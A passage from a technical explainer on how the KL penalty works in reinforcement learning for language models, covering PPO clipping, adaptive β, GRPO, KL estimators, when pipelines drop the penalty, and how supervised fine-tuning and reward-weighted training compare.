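The clip measures change since the start of the current iteration, whereas the penalty measures it from the reference. With the clip alone, the policy could therefore move any distance from the reference, given enough iterations. For example, a token that becomes 20% more likely in each of ten iterations stays within the clip throughout, yet ends up 6.2 times as likely as at the start. Its log ratio is then 1.82, so at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.18 points from the reward each time the policy uses the token.

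The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a limit, but it doesn't strictly enforce that limit, even on a single step. All tokens share the same parameters, so a change made for one token can move another past its limit.

The clip also restricts rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the rare token can rise only to 0.012, while the common token's limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. DAPO therefore raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28, which kept the policy's outputs more varied. Some methods limit a KL estimate at each step instead, but *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves that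 one such limit is equivalent to a clip with particular bounds.

### Adjusting β to reach a chosen divergence

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the divergence in advance and let β vary:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

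new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The target KL was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description. With a target of 10 nats, a measured KL of 11 gives an error of 0.1, so β rises by 1%. A measured KL of 15 gives an error of 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the largest change possible in one adjustment. Doubling β takes at least 35 adjustments, so a single unusual batch has little effect.

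Ten nats is a large change for such short texts. A continuation with a log ratio of 10 is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, although over 24 tokens this averages a factor of only about 1.5 per token. The controller lets developers set the policy's distance from the reference directly, and it adjusts β to hold the policy there. If they fix β instead, they set the penalty per nat and learn the resulting distance afterwards.

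### GRPO, the variant without a value network

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the value network's prediction with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. According to *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of related training methods, GRPO greatly reduces memory use and computation but makes it very hard to tell which tokens deserve credit. GRPO keeps PPO's clip and adds the KL penalty directly to the loss.

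Dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward needed to offset one nat of KL divergence vary from prompt to prompt. A one-point reward gap becomes a 2.3-point advantage gap in the group above but a 2-point gap in a group with two correct answers, while the penalty per nat stays the same. DeepSeek's later version of the method, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), subtracts the mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation.

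If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the penalty still changes the policy. DAPO has no penalty, so such groups would give no gradient, and it replaces their prompts with others.

### Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty in the reward. The log ratio is just a number attached to each sampled token, and the algorithm discourages tokens with a high log ratio just as it discourages low-scoring ones. GRPO puts an estimate of the divergence in the loss, and the program directly calculates how that estimate changes with the policy's parameters.

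These sound like two ways of writing the same thing, but they generally produce different updates. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over the policy's own responses, so the policy affects both the quantity being averaged and how often each response enters the average. For an unbiased estimate k on a single sampled response, the full gradient has two parts:

∇KL = average of ∇k + average of k × ∇log π

Placing k in the loss supplies the first part, and placing it in the reward supplies the second. Whether either is enough depends on k. The three common choices, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

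k1 = log(π / π_ref)

k2 = ½ [log(π / π_ref)]²

k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π / π_ref)

The earlier "yes" and "no" example can test all of them. The reference gives each reply a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives "yes" 0.9, so the true KL is 0.37 nats. Suppose the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of "yes". A small increase in this parameter raises the true KL at a rate of 0.20 nats per unit of log-odds.

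| | On "yes" | On "no" | Average | Gradient if in the reward | Gradient if in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Correct | | | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The estimators k1 and k3 both average to the true KL divergence, but k1 gives the right gradient only in the reward, k2 gives it only in the loss, and k3 gives it in neither. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived the results for the loss. They found losses with the wrong gradient in widely used open-source code and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, and they regard this as a bug rather than a design choice.

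With k1 in the loss, the expected gradient is zero, so the penalty adds noise and no restraint. With k3 in the loss, there is a restraint, but it comes from the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Training then has a different optimum:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three responses A, B and C of the previous section, at β = 1, this gives 0.19, 0.17 and 0.64. The tilted target was 0.23, 0.37 and 0.39. In this example the substitution moves much more probability to the best response than the stated objective calls for.

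The negative gradient for k3 in the reward is worse, because it pushes the policy away from the reference. For example, if the probability of the reply "no" has fallen from 0.5 under the reference to 0.1 under the policy, the k1 penalty is −1.61, which is in effect a bonus. The k3 penalty is never negative. Here it is 2.39, so training makes the reply even rarer.

### Does the choice matter in practice?

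According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO uses k3 because it has lower variance and cannot be negative, which helps to stabilise training. The variance is much lower than that of k1 when the policy is near the reference. For example, if the reference gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the policy gave it 0.6, the standard deviation of k3 would be about 36 times smaller than that of k1. If the policy gave it 0.9, the standard deviation of k3 would be slightly larger than that of k1. A steadier estimate of the divergence also does not necessarily give a better gradient.

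Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They tried k1 and k3 in each position, at values of β from 0.05 to 1:

- k1 in the reward gave stable training.
- k1 in the loss made several runs unstable.
- k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β.
- k3 in the loss was stable despite its incorrect gradient.

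At β = 0.05, the model trained with k1 in the reward did better than the one trained with k3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

Tang and Munos found a smaller difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on similar problems and plotted the reward against the actual KL divergence. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar curves, probably because the two directions of KL nearly coincide when the policy stays close to the reference. This need not conflict with the larger difference that Shah and colleagues found. They compared runs at equal β, and larger β lowered accuracy under both methods, so part of the difference may come from how strongly each method restrains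 the policy at a given β.

The difference was clear when the policy started far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence on the smaller model's own responses, a technique called on-policy distillation. The divergence barely fell with k3 in the loss, but did fall with the correct gradient. Current pipelines use this kind of distillation. For its 2026 V4 models, DeepSeek trains separate specialists with SFT and GRPO, then merges them through on-policy distillation.

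In a long response, the choice of one token affects which tokens follow, and therefore the later divergence. Putting the penalty in the reward captures this effect, because each token's total reward includes every later penalty. A sum of separate token losses leaves the effect out, even if each loss has the correct gradient for its own token. In the distillation experiment, including these later effects reduced the divergence faster.

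Several remedies are in use. REINFORCE++ puts a per-token penalty in the reward, and Moonshot's Kimi team added a k2 penalty, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also uses k2, because k3 contains an exponential that is unstable over whole responses. For a response with a log ratio of −5, k2 is 12.5 and k3 is about 142. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

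DeepSeek-V3.2 instead multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at generation. This corrects for changes in the policy since it produced the batch, and it restores the missing part of the gradient because the program also differentiates through the ratio. In the example, the result is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that uncorrected k3 gave huge weights to sampled tokens that were much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, and that the resulting noise accumulated and degraded later samples. The correction works token by token, so it still leaves out the effect of each token on later divergences.

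### Which model should the policy stay close to?

The reference model is usually the model after supervised training. In the 2019 style tasks, this was GPT-2 after further training on a collection of books. Lambert notes that developers can also use an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run, which lets them reset the reference periodically.

Resetting the reference weakens the limit on how far the policy can move from the original reference. Suppose training reaches its target exactly, the target becomes the new reference, and training continues with the same reward and β. After n rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β), which is the target of a single round with β divided by n. In the A, B and C example, two rounds at β = 2 give probabilities of 0.23, 0.37 and 0.39, the same as the target for one round at β = 1. Each round may change the policy only a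 little, but after enough rounds the policy will keep little of the original reference's preferences.

Developers may want to leave out the KL penalty when answers can be checked and training is long. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

The anchor can also be the policy that generated the current data. In large runs, some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so the responses often come from a slightly outdated copy. Long tasks with web searches or other tools lengthen the delay. Even with identical parameters, generation software can calculate slightly different probabilities from training software. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring the penalty from the generating policy, using probabilities recorded during generation. This method needs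 no separate reference model.

Zhang's training rule relies on the fact that all responses have the same modified reward at the optimum. For whole responses, it minimises the variance of the modified reward across samples from the generating policy. This requires several responses per prompt, but Zhang also derives a token-level version that needs only one response and no value network. Do and colleagues use a similar idea with a conventional reference, fitting the log ratio to the advantage by least squares. They report better results than existing methods on mathematics and programming tests.

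If the KL penalty's reference model is updated along with the policy, the penalty limits the size of each step, much as clipping does. It cannot by itself preserve the original model, but it can still keep training stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch with GRPO, so there was no original model to preserve. When rewards were sparse and came only at the end, GRPO's error grew during training unless the loss included a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the samples.

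### Who keeps the penalty?

Many recent pipelines leave out the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference. Whether they do depends mainly on the source of the reward. With a learned reward model, the penalty helps keep the policy to responses for which the scores are valid. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution applies the same rule to every response, however unusual, so the penalty is largely unnecessary for this purpose.

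*DAPO* makes a related argument. It accepts the penalty in RLHF, where the aim is to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from where it began, but considers it unnecessary when training a model to write long chains of reasoning, because that changes the model's distribution greatly anyway. DAPO rewards an answer with 1 if it matches the known solution and −1 otherwise. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50% with DAPO. The paper breaks down that gain by changes such as the wider clip and the replacement of uninformative prompts, but gives no separate result for removing the penalty. The argument also shows only that a penalty would hinder a large change, not that the change has no drawbacks.

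*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, calls this common practice. Its developers removed the penalty to allow less restricted updates, and found that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. They used checkable rewards for general tasks as well as mathematics. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) set the penalty coefficient β to 0 for rule-based rewards. *DeepTool* (2026) included the penalty in its loss but set the coefficient to 0.0, so a KL term in a formula does not prove that the run used a penalty.

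Some training runs on checkable answers still use the penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* used a small coefficient of 0.001 for school mathematics problems, and *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* kept a penalty in both its PPO and GRPO runs. A penalty can also help when the training responses come from outdated copies of the policy. When Shah and colleagues trained on such responses, runs without a penalty became unstable, but training stayed steady at β = 0.005 with either the k1 estimate in the reward or the k3 estimate in the loss.

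DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with both kinds of reward in a single stage. Rules score reasoning and agent tasks, while a language model that judges responses, called a generative reward model, scores general tasks against criteria written for each prompt. The developers kept the KL term but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty, or none, could improve performance in mathematics. They also used separate rewards to discourage excessive length and language mixing. A check on the final answer would miss these faults, which staying close to the reference model would otherwise help prevent.

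Learned rewards are also still used. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses automatic checks where it can. For other tasks, it trains a generative reward model on pairs of responses and converts that model's judgments into Bradley–Terry win rates. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty to a reference model.

Dropping the penalty also saves memory and compute. PPO uses four networks: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model. GRPO removes the value network, an automatic checker can replace the reward model, and setting β to zero removes the need for the reference model, leaving only the policy. A run without the penalty still uses clipping and a limited number of updates, and stopping early can restrain the policy much as the penalty does. But almost all the evidence for leaving the penalty out comes from tasks with checkable answers,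 so it only weakly supports doing so when the reward model is fitted to human judgments.

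## What does further supervised training on human labels do instead?

With enough data and training, SFT makes the policy produce each response about as often as it appears in the labels. The people who supply the labels therefore determine the target distribution.

Fan derives this from the loss. Let p(y) be the share of labels for a prompt that consist of response y. The average SFT loss is then

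−Σ p(y) log π(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

Training cannot change H(p), the entropy of the labels, so it lowers the loss only by lowering KL(p ‖ π), the forward KL from the labels to the policy.

Responses A, B and C again have reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. If people asked to write a response produce them at rates of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the reference model has an average loss of 1.14 on their responses, made up of 0.80 of entropy and 0.33 of divergence. Training removes the divergence, so the model ends up producing each response at the same rate as people do. Starting from a different reference would change the initial loss but not these final probabilities. The tilted target does depend on the reference, because each of its probabilities has the reference probability as a factor.

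### Demonstrations, corrections and chosen responses

Suppose people correct the model by rewriting every A as a B and leave the other responses alone. Then 95% of the labels are B and 5% are C. Plain SFT trains on the corrected text as a demonstration and does not use the faulty original.

For comparisons, suppose the reference generates two responses, people choose between them as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the policy trains on the winner. The targets are:

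| Training signal | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Demonstrations | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Corrections | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| Chosen responses | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Reward with penalty, β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 1.55 |

The rates for writers and correctors are invented, so the table doesn't show which method is better. If writers always produced C, the target would have an expected reward of 3. But a policy that matches its writers also matches their average quality, so if they rarely write C, the policy will rarely produce it.

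Almost half the chosen responses are As, even though the labelers judge well. This is because 36% of the pairs consist of two As, so the labeler can only choose an A.

### Why one round on winners can at most double a response

A response can win as the first member of a pair or as the second. Let W(y) be the probability that y beats an opponent drawn from the reference, counting a meeting of two identical responses as one half. The share of winners that are y is

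2 × π_ref(y) × W(y)

W(y) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so a response's share of the winners can be at most twice its reference probability. For C, W is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.90, so its share of the winners is 2 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.09. Even if C beat A and B every time, its share would be 9.75%, the fraction of pairs that contain at least one C. With four responses to choose from, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a response's share can be at most four times its reference probability, by the same argument.

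The penalised optimum at β = 1 raises C's probability nearly eightfold, and a reward model can learn the necessary scores from the same comparisons. The score gap can keep growing as the win rate approaches 100%. A gap of 3 means that C beats A 95% of the time, and a gap of 7 means 99.9%. Widening the gap from 3 to 7 barely changes C's share of the winners, but in the tilted target it raises the factor by which C gains on A from 20 to about 1,100. A policy trained on rewards can therefore move much further on the same labels, but it also depends more on score differences that are hard to measure, because telling a 95% win rate from a 99.9% one takes many comparisons.

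In this example, one round of training on winners has roughly the same effect as a strong penalty, such as β = 3, where the tilted target is 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11. Developers could repeat the procedure, each time drawing new pairs from the updated policy and asking people to judge them. C's share would then rise from 0.09 after the first round to 0.16, 0.27 and 0.43, passing the β = 1 target in the fourth round.

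The bound applies to the average over many pairs. With real text there may be only one pair per prompt, and the labels then put all their probability on a single winner. A model trained to convergence on these labels would memorise the winners. Developers stop training long before that and rely on the model to learn what the winners have in common.

### The two gradients

The gradient is the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side, and they differ in only two places. In gradient form:

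SFT: average of ∇log π(y|x), over labelled responses

Reinforcement learning: average of advantage × ∇log π(y|x), over the policy's own responses

For a small example, give each of A, B and C its own logit, the raw score that a network converts into a probability. Before training, the average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The first push on each logit is:

| | A | B | C |
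|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | −0.300 | +0.175 | +0.125 |
| SFT on demonstrations | −0.400 | +0.350 | +0.050 |
| SFT on chosen responses | −0.124 | +0.084 | +0.040 |

In reinforcement learning, the push on a response is its advantage times its current probability. C has five times B's advantage but gets a smaller push at first because the policy seldom produces C. In SFT, the push on a response is its share of the labels minus its current probability.

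SFT on demonstrations trains the policy to continue text that people began. In use, the policy continues its own text, including mistakes that the demonstrations may never have shown it how to recover from. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that learning on-policy can give better performance than learning from a fixed dataset, even when the same expert supervises both. SFT on chosen responses avoids part of this problem at first because the responses come from the model, but they become outdated as the model changes.

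SFT raises the probability of every response in the dataset, including a labeler's errors. In the table, A loses probability only because the three probabilities must add up to 1. Reinforcement learning lowers A's probability directly whenever the policy samples it. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, uses learning theory to argue that this matters. A careless teacher who supplies only correct examples can leave out the ones that would expose a wrong rule. A learner that tries out its own answers will eventually apply the wrong rule and be told it is wrong.

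Replacing the advantage with a weight of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones makes reinforcement learning amount to SFT on the model's own correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this variant and found that the model learned and forgot about as much as it did with full reinforcement learning. In that comparison, the source of the responses therefore mattered more than lowering the probability of incorrect ones.

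SFT provides a target token at every position. Reinforcement learning usually provides one score for the whole response, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to it. In the worked PPO update, the response's three tokens had policy probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 and advantages of 0.36, −0.14 and 0.23. PPO's first step pushes their logits by 0.18, −0.08 and 0.18, whereas SFT on the same response would push them by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

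The SFT signal is stronger, but it depends only on how unlikely each token was, not on how much the token matters to the answer. An unusual phrase can therefore get a larger update than the fact that makes the answer correct. Goldberg notes that SFT also penalises equally good paraphrases, but finds this objection unconvincing because supervised training works well in practice.

Plain supervised fine-tuning cannot use a prompt that has no response. Once a reward model exists, reinforcement learning needs only prompts, so the same human judgments can guide training on more prompts. However, the reward model's scores on new prompts are predictions and can be wrong.

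### Nothing holds the policy near its starting point

Plain SFT has no penalty for moving away from the reference. How far the policy moves depends on how much the labels differ from the reference, the learning rate and when training stops. In the demonstration example, one gradient step of size 1 changes the policy's probabilities to 0.42, 0.52 and 0.06, which is 0.07 nats from the reference in reverse KL. At convergence the distance is 0.33 nats. Stopping early can therefore keep the policy closer to the reference, but developers cannot set the strength of this constraint in units of reward per nat.

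The difference is clearest when several answers are equally good. Suppose B and C are both correct and A is not. The fully correct policy nearest the starting model drops A and keeps the 7-to-1 ratio of B to C, at a divergence of 0.92 nats. If the labels contain only C, SFT produces an equally accurate policy 3.00 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that SFT can end arbitrarily far from the starting model. They prove, in an idealised setting, that policy gradients with right-or-wrong rewards reach the nearest fully correct policy even without a KL penalty. An ordinary gradient step need not do so. In this example, it pushes B seven times as hard as C because B is more common, so the ratio changes.

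Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. If the two never produce the same output, and the model shows the old behaviour a fraction s of the time, the forward KL on new data is −log(1 − s) plus a constant. The logarithmic term falls from 0.69 at s = 0.5 to 0.11 at s = 0.1 and 0 at s = 0. SFT on new data alone therefore removes the old behaviour completely, although the model could represent both perfectly. If 20% of the training data shows the old behaviour, the optimal model also shows it 20% of the time.

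They contrast this with a reverse-KL objective that preserves the old behaviour. However, the two objectives differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the divergence, because only the reverse-KL target already included the old behaviour. Their model also has no prompts, so it cannot show how much training on one kind of question changes the answers to another.

### When the policy cannot match its target

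The direction of the divergence matters only when the policy cannot match its target exactly, because a policy that could match any distribution would bring both divergences to zero. The SFT loss is large where people give responses to which the policy assigns very low probability, while the loss in penalised reinforcement learning is large where the policy gives responses that have very low probability under the tilted target.

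Consider a deliberately limited model that picks a first name and a surname independently. The target is "Marie Curie" and "Albert Einstein" at 49.5% each, with 0.5% for each of the two mismatched names. The model cannot represent the connection between the names, so it has to choose between two imperfect policies:

| | Each name at 50% | "Marie" and "Curie" at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mismatched names | 50% | 2% |
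| Forward KL from the target | 0.64 | 3.87 |
| Reverse KL to the target | 1.61 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is lower for the first policy, which produces both scientists' names but outputs "Marie Einstein" or "Albert Curie" half the time. Reverse KL is lower for the second, which nearly always produces a correct name but rarely Einstein's.

Real language models choose the surname after seeing the first name, so they can learn this pairing easily. But they face similar compromises when the right answer depends on something they do not know or cannot work out. SFT then tends to spread probability over plausible answers, including wrong ones, while penalised reinforcement learning tends to keep to a narrower set. Neither tendency shows whether the target is good. If the reward is badly learned, minimising reverse KL to the target it defines concentrates the model on responses that are bad in the same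 way.

### Adding a KL term to supervised training

Nothing prevents developers from adding an anchor to SFT. One form is

loss = L_SFT + α KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where α sets the strength of the anchor. Both parts are now forward divergences, and the minimum is a weighted average of the labels and the reference:

π(y) = [p(y) + α π_ref(y)] / (1 + α)

With the demonstrations above and α = 1, this gives 0.40, 0.525 and 0.075, halfway between the two. Adding an equal number of the reference's own responses to the dataset would give the same optimum. The average always keeps a fixed share of the reference's probability for each response. The tilted target multiplies that probability by a different factor for each response, so it can eliminate a bad response almost entirely.

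Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested such a term, which they call self-distillation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. The KL term anchored the model to a copy of itself saved after one pass over the known facts. Accuracy on held-out facts the model had known before training fell by about 15 points from its peak under plain SFT, and by about 2 points with the KL term. The model learned almost as many new facts with the term as without it.

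Methods that penalised changes in the network's parameters did much worse than the KL term, with 78% to 84% accuracy on the held-out facts against 91%. Training on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points without the KL term and by 1.7 points with it. An automatic judge rated responses from the model trained with the KL term slightly higher than those from plain SFT.

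Kaplan and colleagues calculate the divergence in this supervised term at each token of the training texts, whereas the usual penalty in reinforcement learning applies to text the policy generates. The supervised term therefore cannot penalise an odd output that appears only in the policy's own samples.

### Does imitation teach a model to invent?

Less obviously, SFT may train a model to give unsupported answers when people write labels that contain information the model lacks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a public lecture in April 2023, available as Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder reported his example, in which the training data asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". This trains a model that has stored the fact to report what it has stored, but trains a model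 that hasn't to answer confidently without the information. The label is correct either way, and the person who wrote it cannot tell whether the model has stored the fact. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an Alignment Forum post, traces the problem to demonstrators who have information the model lacks.

Goldberg points out that the opposite mismatch can also occur, because a model trained on another model's answers may learn to say "I don't know" about things it does know.

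Rewards can in principle teach a model when to answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −2. If the model's best guess is right with probability q, guessing scores q − 2(1 − q) on average, which is better than "I don't know" only when q is above two thirds. Goldberg suggests rewards of this kind and concludes that truthful question answering requires reinforcement learning, on the grounds that nobody knows which facts the model has learned.

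Schulman was more cautious. According to The Decoder, he said that a reward model fitted to rankings predicts which answer people like better, but does not effectively measure how much better or more correct it is. Labelers may also lack the information to check a claim, and they tend to reward what sounds right. A reward model that cannot detect a false statement will not lower the policy's reward for making one.

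Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that training which updates the whole network can teach it the new fact, much as its original training did. The other was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper found fewer hallucinations after SFT than after reinforcement learning, although another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. The paper measured hallucinations on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should come from the supplied text, so its result does not settle what happens when a model answers from memory.

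Later experiments also found that unfamiliar facts in SFT data do harm, but their explanations differ. *PRISM* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Gekhman and colleagues, in which hallucinations increased as models eventually learned the unfamiliar examples. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect. When they left the unfamiliar facts out of the training data, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at about 96%.

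They then asked whether the model had picked up a habit of guessing or had overwritten what it knew. They taught it the countries of invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. The model knew none of these facts beforehand, so a general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had city-like names and by at most 4 when they had random codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names.

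The experiment is good evidence about why models lose facts, but it tests Schulman's claim only indirectly. It counts wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, whereas Schulman was mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer. A habit of guessing might also spread more readily from city-like names than from random codes.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing the habit itself. They split training answers into separate claims and questioned a 4-billion-parameter base model to find out which claims it could recall consistently. They then built three versions of the dataset with the same prompts and the same number of refusals, changing the share of known claims among those that required knowledge. They asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people:

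| Known claims in training | Refusals | Share of claims supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 40% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39% | 3,680 |

All three datasets contained 302 refusals, but only the model trained entirely on known claims refused often. This fits Schulman's account, because the other two models were trained on many answers containing unknown claims. However, training on data where half the claims were known gave nearly the same accuracy as training on data where none were, so the effect does not grow steadily. Becker and colleagues tested only one model and one dataset, and the number of claims per answer also varied somewhat.

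The model trained on known claims was cautious, but it also gave the fewest correct facts in total. In a separate test, a model trained with the full method refused 79% of unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT. However, a larger share of its refusals were to answerable questions.

These results weaken Goldberg's claim that reinforcement learning is necessary. Supervised training can teach a model to state only what it knows if developers first find out what that is. But when Becker and colleagues used the model's own answers as targets, the share of supported claims did not improve, because those answers contained the model's errors.

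Later training stages can help too. Becker and colleagues tested public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the same biographies. The share of supported claims was 31% after supervised fine-tuning, 46% after training on preferred and rejected responses, and 52% after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then to 229. Most of the change came before reinforcement learning. Each stage also used different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

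### What supervised training does better

SFT takes much less computation per example, because it does not have to generate responses and runs only one network. Shenfeld and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on large models as needing too much computation to run easily to convergence, and built a small image-classification task partly for this reason. SFT does not save labelling time, since a person can take far longer to write a good demonstration than to compare responses.

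SFT is also more stable, because its dataset stays fixed while the policy changes and it doesn't rely on a value network's predictions or a reward model's scores. Part of this stability comes from using only positive examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a simple loss that also lowered the probability of incorrect responses, and found that training with it was unstable.

The most important advantage of further supervised training is that it can teach the model things it never produces by itself. In a run of two million samples, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, a response with a probability of one in a million would appear about twice unless training on other responses made it more common. A single demonstration lets the model train on that response immediately. Fan makes the related point that methods that reweight samples from a reference model need supervised training first in practice,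 so that there are good responses to reweight.

Supervised training can introduce behaviour that a model does not yet produce, often a new format. Lambert describes the supervised stage as teaching formatting and the basis of following instructions, and preference training as adjusting style afterwards. Reinforcement learning cannot reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it, so Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase with supervised examples first, then using rewards to teach the model when to say it.

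## Can a supervised loss reach the same solution without reinforcement learning?

Supervised training can fit any distribution that developers can sample from. They cannot sample directly from the tilted target, so they can use samples from the reference model and correct for the difference between the two distributions.

### Weighting responses by their reward

SFT on samples from the target π* would have the loss −Σ π*(y) log π(y), and would therefore minimise the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π). Substituting the formula for π* turns this loss into

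−(1/Z) Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) log π(y)

For a single prompt, 1/Z only rescales the loss, so it can be dropped. This leaves reward-weighted SFT, which is the SFT loss on the reference model's own responses with each response weighted by e^(r(y)/β). Fan proves that minimising this loss finds the policy closest to the tilted target in forward KL, whereas penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL to the same target. If the policy can represent the target exactly, both methods have the same optimum.

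In the running example at β = 1, the weights of A, B and C are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, which turn the reference's proportions into the target's.

However, a few heavily weighted responses can dominate training. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this, where w is each sample's weight. In the example, 1,000 reference samples are worth about 280 equally weighted ones at β = 1, and only 67 at β = 0.5.

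The method fails when the reference rarely produces good responses. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference, but its reward is high enough to raise that to one half under the target. A dataset of 10,000 reference samples would have a 99% chance of not including it. If the dataset did include it, that one response would have about 99% of the total weight. Reinforcement learning starts with the same problem but can overcome it, because its samples change as the policy improves.

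Fan compared a form of reward weighting with SFT and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and equal training budgets. The reward-weighted model solved 106 of 256 problems, the SFT model 100 and the GRPO model 97. These differences are too small to show which method is better. A separate test, with samples kept close to the reference, compared the directions in which the methods changed the model. PPO and GRPO updates were almost identical in direction (a cosine similarity of 1.00), but GRPO and reward-weighted SFT updates had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, even though the two methods share a target.

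### Training on the best of several responses

Best-of-n fine-tuning avoids exponential weights. The policy generates n responses to each prompt, and the policy is then trained with plain SFT on the response that the reward model scores highest. Because the scores come from a reward model, developers can increase n without collecting more labels.

In the example, C wins whenever it appears, so its share of the winners is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 19% for n = 4 and 56% for n = 16. At n = 4, the winners are 13% A, 68% B and 19% C. Their expected reward is 1.24, and their distribution diverges from the reference by 0.50 nats. The tilted target with the same divergence has an expected reward of 1.44.

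Best-of-n does worse here because it uses only the order of the scores. C's share would be the same whether its score were 1.1 or 300. Ignoring the sizes of the scores loses information when they are accurate, but it also limits the damage from one score that is far too high, since no response can become more than n times as common in one round. Best-of-n also requires generating n responses for every training example.

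### Deriving direct preference optimisation

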